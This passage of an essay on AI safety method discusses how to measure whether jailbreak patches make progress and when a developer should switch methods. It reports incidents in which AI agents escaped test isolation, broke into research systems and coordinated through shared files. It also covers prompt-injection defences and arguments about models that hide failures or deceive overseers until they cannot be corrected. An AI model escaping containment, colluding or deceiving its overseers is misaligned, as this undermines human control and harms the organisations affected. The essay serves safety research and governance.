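
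### A workable study

An outside institute could measure all five indicators by following one developer for about a year. The developer would keep a dated log of its patches. Each entry would record the failures that prompted the patch, their class, what the developer changed, and whether the patch repairs damage from an earlier one. The developer would also keep a working copy of each version of the system. For severity, it could use the common rating system for jailbreaks that Ferreira described.

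Before the developer starts work on a patch, the institute would randomly split the related failures in two, give the developer one half and withhold the other. The withheld half provides the numerator of the transfer ratio. Withholding a working jailbreak leaves the public exposed, so the institute should withhold only mild ones, and only for a couple of weeks. For a serious failure, it should hand over everything at once and have its own testers write new variants after the patch is finished. Those variants also make a better test of adaptive attacks, because the testers can study the patch first.

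Attack teams would each have a fixed budget, such as 40 hours. They would attack the versions from before and after a patch without being told which was which. One team should start with the old version and another with the new one, since a team learns from its first target. If a team fails within the budget, the institute should record its time as "more than 40 hours" rather than 40.

If two teams each spent 40 hours on each of the 30 patches, the work would take 2,400 hours and cost $360,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their experts. Testing every fifth patch would cost $72,000, and automated attacks could cover the others. When Timm and colleagues compared random and expert-designed attacks on the two weaker models, the weak points ranked in almost the same order under both (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject). Random search is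 therefore a cheap way to notice where a patch has made things better or worse, though it would miss attacks that adapt to the system's answers.

The developer would also record a prediction before testing each patch. It might predict that the patch will block 70 per cent of the sealed failures and wrongly block two more harmless requests in every 10,000. If the patch then blocks only 8 per cent of the failures, the developer has misunderstood either the failure or its own repair. But a developer who correctly predicts that an emergency filter will block 10 per cent knows that the filter is narrow and that the real repair still has to be made.

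The study would have limits even if everyone cooperated. Variants of one jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 variants of a single failure are much weaker evidence than ten variants of each of 40 failures. A year may be too short to see whether D rises as patches accumulate. A developer that knows an institute is watching may also build broader patches than usual, which would be good for its users but make the results a poor guide to other companies.

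### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders can't calculate most of these indicators today because companies tend to announce a repair with little more than its success against the reported failure, as Anthropic did when it repaired Fable 5. A company that wanted others to be able to check its progress would have to publish:

- the date, class and severity of each patch, and whether it repairs damage from an earlier one
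- the share of source failures and of sealed failures that the patch blocks, with the number tested
- the share of harmless requests blocked before and after, both in ordinary traffic and among close look-alikes
- the time or money that attackers needed before and after, along with their skill, tools and budget
- the number of new failures in each class, with enough about traffic, testing hours and bounty rules to interpret it
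- the prediction for each patch, including the ones that failed.

None of this requires publishing a working jailbreak or the exact threshold of a classifier. Companies could withhold the details of a patch until attackers can no longer use them, and give an outside institute the full records in the meantime. To prove that it hasn't edited a prediction, a company can publish a hash of the prediction file the day it's written and release the file later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

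Classes would be harder to agree on than dates or hashes. Each company will be tempted to define the classes so that its own repeat rate looks low, so comparisons between companies would mean little unless someone outside the companies wrote the list.

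## When the evidence should prompt a change of method

Even a developer who measured all five indicators every month would not know when to give up on a method. A bad trend can reverse, so there may always be a reason to try one more patch.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend pressed this point against Lakatos in *Consolations for the Specialist*, published in 1970 in the same book as Lakatos's essay. He argued that a standard for abandoning theories has practical force only if it includes a time limit. Lakatos had set none, with good reason, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Prout's idea about atomic weights recovered when chemists discovered isotopes, about a century after he proposed it. But if scientists may wait, Feyerabend asked, why shouldn't they wait a little longer, since a recovery might come just after any deadline they choose?

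In a paper the following year, Lakatos accepted that there is no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He replied that a scientist may rationally stay with one even after a rival has overtaken it, but must keep a public record of its performance and admit how badly it is doing. He wrote that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He also thought journals should refuse such scientists' papers and foundations should refuse them money.

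This arrangement suits a university better than a company. Lakatos could let the individual physicist persist because someone else controlled the funding and could refuse it. An AI developer does the research, pays for it and sells the result, while users and the public bear much of the risk. A team can reasonably keep improving refusal training for as long as it likes, but whether to rely on that training in the next release is a separate decision that must be made before the release date.

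### Learning from crashes

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks developers should keep patching. He was arguing against a proposal to pause AI development for alignment research, which he expected to yield nothing deep unless researchers worked with the systems themselves. He compares AI safety to aviation, where engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, regulators require inspections, and crashes from that cause stop. Engineers also test in advance and build in redundancy, and Decker expects AI developers to make their systems safe in the same way.

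Aviation has an impressive record of learning from failures. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight within three months. Investigators at Farnborough in England put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it split, which showed that metal fatigue had weakened the cabin. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand fatigue. By the standard taken from Lakatos, this was a progressive repair because it prevented future crashes.

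Critics of the comparison ask whether the same treatment would control a person. A prisoner's guards might be slower and less clever than he is, but strong enough to punish him. If they punish every escape attempt until he stops trying, they may conclude that they can safely make him stronger than themselves. His good behaviour shows that he has learned what happens when they catch him, but it is poor evidence of what he will do once they can't punish him.

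An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits neither picture perfectly. During an internal cybersecurity test, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), agents meant to work separately exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software service. The comparison with testing aeroplanes in a wind tunnel is imperfect because aeroplanes do not cooperate to pass. But the agents seem to have been trying to score well on the test rather than waiting for a chance to escape. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

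OpenAI responded much as the aviation industry would, investigating with outside help and rebuilding the isolation around its research systems. On 20 September an agent got out again, using a mistake in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

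Both sides can cite this second escape as evidence. The first repair had left another way out, as opponents of patching would expect, but the damage was far smaller and the monitoring worked, as Decker would expect. Two incidents are too few to show which pattern will last.

### The developers' defence

Many safety researchers at AI companies also defend learning by trial and error. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues that new models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly, so he expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. That would leave people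 time to fail repeatedly and learn from it.

Researchers can also create failures on purpose, as the Farnborough investigators did when they wore out a fuselage in a tank. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, values "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to test repairs on. A team can then practise on a deceptive model before a dangerous one appears.

Even these defenders limit their claims to models that people can still supervise. Leike described current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once models are superhuman. That point is getting closer. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used a team of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. Few people could check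 each step of such work as it happens.

### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that trial and error works in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), he argues that if it also works for AI, people will probably survive, so anyone worried about extinction should focus on the cases where it doesn't.

One such situation is when training hides failures. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They soon stop their code from reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to a rater, including mistakes raters tend to overlook. The penalty Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning had a similar effect on a small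 scale.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future AI for a cheap fusion generator to run in a garage. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, and no test of how well it generated power would have led anyone to ask. Leaded petrol was a slower version of the same problem. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to last decades to reveal what it did to people.

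Finally, the first failure may do too much damage for developers to learn from it. Wentworth mentions two widely discussed ways this could happen. A model's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get its design right the first time, or a model might deceive its developers by behaving well until they can no longer correct it.

Hidden failures are a serious problem for any measurement of patches, because a transfer ratio can include only failures that somebody has found. But Wentworth goes too far in calling training on human feedback "uniquely terrible". The automated repairs that Chen and colleagues studied also improved results on tests the repairers had never seen. Developers can also make failures more visible through monitoring and audits.

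Wentworth's advice is also better suited to a researcher choosing a topic than to a developer. In situations where trial and error works, people survive only if somebody does the trials and fixes the errors. It is harder to know how far those situations extend. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from 2025, considers starting with an AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training, and carefully working towards one that accepts it everywhere. Even its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

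So the choice depends on the kind of failure. If a chatbot insults a customer, people notice at once, and the harm is small enough that they can fix the problem afterwards. If it gives real help with a pathogen, the first sign might be an outbreak. If a model quietly weakened the safety training of its successors, people might not notice until it was too late to undo.

### Comparing the costs

A developer can set out the choice as a comparison of expected costs over, say, three years:

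cost of continuing = U + H + pL

cost of switching = C + H′ + p′L

U is the cost of maintaining the present method, and C is the cost of introducing and running a rival. L is the loss from an irreversible failure. Under the present method, H is the expected harm from ordinary failures and p is the probability of an irreversible one. H′ and p′ are the same quantities under the rival. The amounts below are invented.

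| | Keep patching | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep or switching cost | $30 million | $80 million |
| Expected harm from ordinary failures | $40 million | $15 million |
| Total so far | $70 million | $95 million |
| Expected harm from an unrecoverable failure costing $100 billion | 0.1% chance: $100 million | 0.02% chance: $20 million |
| Total | $170 million | $115 million |

If every failure is recoverable, patching costs $25 million less than switching, even though it leads to more than twice as much harm. The risk of a single unrecoverable failure can make switching the better choice, although that failure will almost certainly not happen under either method. Since the failure would cost $100 billion, switching is worthwhile here if it lowers the probability of that failure by more than one in 4,000 ($25 million divided by $100 billion).

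No ordinary test can detect such a small difference. It takes about 12,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a probability is below one in 4,000, and nobody can run even one trial of a catastrophe. The developer therefore needs a reason to think the rival method would stop something the present method would miss. Without that requirement, the developer could use the calculation to justify almost anything, because a large enough L makes any imagined difference in probability decisive.

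Some experts' estimates are far above these invented figures. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. This is one person's judgement. But if the choice of method changed a 5 per cent risk by even a hundredth of its size, the difference would be one in 2,000, twice what the example requires, and extinction would cost far more than $100 billion.

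### What a developer could switch to

Some alternatives don't depend on recognising harmful wording. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, protects AI agents from prompt injection by limiting what the agents can do, regardless of what they read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the document's name and send the document to Bob. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the name. An instruction hidden in the email therefore can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and uses this to check each action against security rules before taking it. It can refuse, for example, to send a document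 to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

On a standard set of agent tasks called AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a small loss for a defence that doesn't need a patch for each new wording. But a misleading email can still make the second model extract the wrong document name, and the defence depends on someone writing good rules. CaMeL also doesn't address users who ask for help with a weapon.

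Filtering the training data addresses that user more directly. In another 2025 project, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed normally on unrelated tests and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of text. Unlike a classifier, this protection remains when a developer publishes a model's weights. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

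A third option is to restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and 日本時事新聞 describes two similar OpenAI programmes, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists. Vetting users reduces the number of possible attackers without making any filter more accurate. But it doesn't protect against a failure like the one in July, because no outside user was involved.

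### Layers that fail in different cases

None of these methods covers every failure, so a developer would normally add one to the existing safeguards. The new method's overall success rate is then a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Suppose the existing safeguards let through 10 of 1,000 attacks. A new method that blocks 900 of the 1,000 might stop all 10 of those or none.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques in this way. They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

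- making the system safe costs more than developers will pay
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals
- several AIs collude
- narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly
- answers are about as hard to check as to produce
- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

By their assessment, training on human feedback may fail in five of these conditions, all except the first and the fourth. Training on an AI's feedback and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, may fail in the same five, and both also carry a risk of collusion. Representation engineering, which changes the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty, may fail in only two, early pretence and dangerous generalisation. Debate, in which two AIs argue in front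 of a human judge, does not have the problem with pretence. Combining these assessments gives the number of conditions in which every layer may fail.

| Techniques used together | Conditions in which all may fail |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback, AI feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training | 5 |
| Human feedback, representation engineering | 2 |
| Human feedback, representation engineering, debate | 1 |

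The first two additions leave the count unchanged, while representation engineering removes three conditions. The remaining condition is dangerous generalisation, which only one of the seven techniques avoids. That technique is a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little commercial reason to choose it.

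These judgements are exploratory, and Dung and Mai did not measure how likely any of the failures are. Some of the judgements are debatable. For example, they classify one technique, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, as safe from pretence and collusion, but they concede in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Nobody seems to have built debate into a leading model. The comparison is still a good way to choose what to test next, because it gives a specific reason to expect a new layer to catch failures that the old ones miss.

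Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, a developer could study ways of training agents not to resist shutdown before it needs them, and switch to them if resistance became a serious problem. An alternative method will be available in an emergency only if someone has already funded that research.

### Conditions fixed in advance

A developer could commit to changing its method if transfer stays low for several rounds of patching, the effort needed to break the model stays flat over the same rounds, and testers have already tried a rival method that fails in different cases. Low transfer alone might mean only that the testers had become more inventive. If there is no rival method, the developer can't switch, but can delay the release.

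The number of rounds can come from a simple calculation. Suppose a degenerating method gives a low transfer ratio in 80 per cent of rounds, and a healthy one does so in 20 per cent by bad luck. If p is the chance of a low result in one round, the average wait for k low results in a row is

(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) × pᵏ)

| Low results in a row | Average wait if the method is degenerating | Average wait for a false alarm if it is healthy |
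|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 2 | 2.8 | 30 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 155 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 780 |

With one round a month, a rule of waiting for three low results in a row would detect a degenerating method after about five months on average, and would raise a false alarm about a healthy one roughly every 13 years. The real figures would be worse if low results came in clusters, for instance after a skilled new attacker arrived. Also requiring that the cost to break the model had stayed flat would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

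This is the kind of time limit Feyerabend demanded. It is somewhat arbitrary, but the developer can see the drawbacks of a longer or shorter one. Five months is far too long to wait when the next failure could be unrecoverable. In that case, one poor result or a credible argument that the method would miss such a failure should be enough to hold back a release.

A developer can adopt a new method and still keep the old one. Antivirus companies kept signatures as one layer of defense, and Android's engineers used memory-safe languages mainly for new code. When setting the condition for a change in advance, the developer should therefore specify which failures it will no longer trust the old method to prevent.

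Setting conditions beforehand is already common in AI safety policy. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies choose risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the safeguards for them aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. OpenAI applied such a threshold in September 2026, when, according to its *Path to Astra*, it judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

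Such thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. None seems to depend on whether each new round of repairs achieves less than the last, so a developer could keep using a degenerating method for years without crossing one.

### Who could enforce them

Such a condition most obviously belongs in the review a company already holds before each release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

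The company still makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Leaders who want to release a product may be reluctant to enforce a rule against it, though they have sometimes held back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

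Reviewers who assess one model at a time can also miss a decline across successive models. If a developer adds enough narrow patches before each review, every version might pass while the method gets steadily worse. To detect this, reviewers would need the results of earlier repairs, including the predictions that failed.

A safety case could require those records. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as a future goal. If the argument in that documentation relied on patches, developers could state which results would defeat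 it, and reviewers could check for those results at the next stage.

Outside assessors would be harder for a company to ignore. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's work from inside, with agreed procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. Such a group could hold the sealed test failures and report when a condition had been met. The record would then be public, as Lakatos wanted, even if the company kept the power to decide whether to change its method.

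Governments can overrule a company, and OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows that officials can act quickly, but they had only one documented technique to check. An agency with its own set of related, unpublished attacks could have asked for a broader fix before the model returned.
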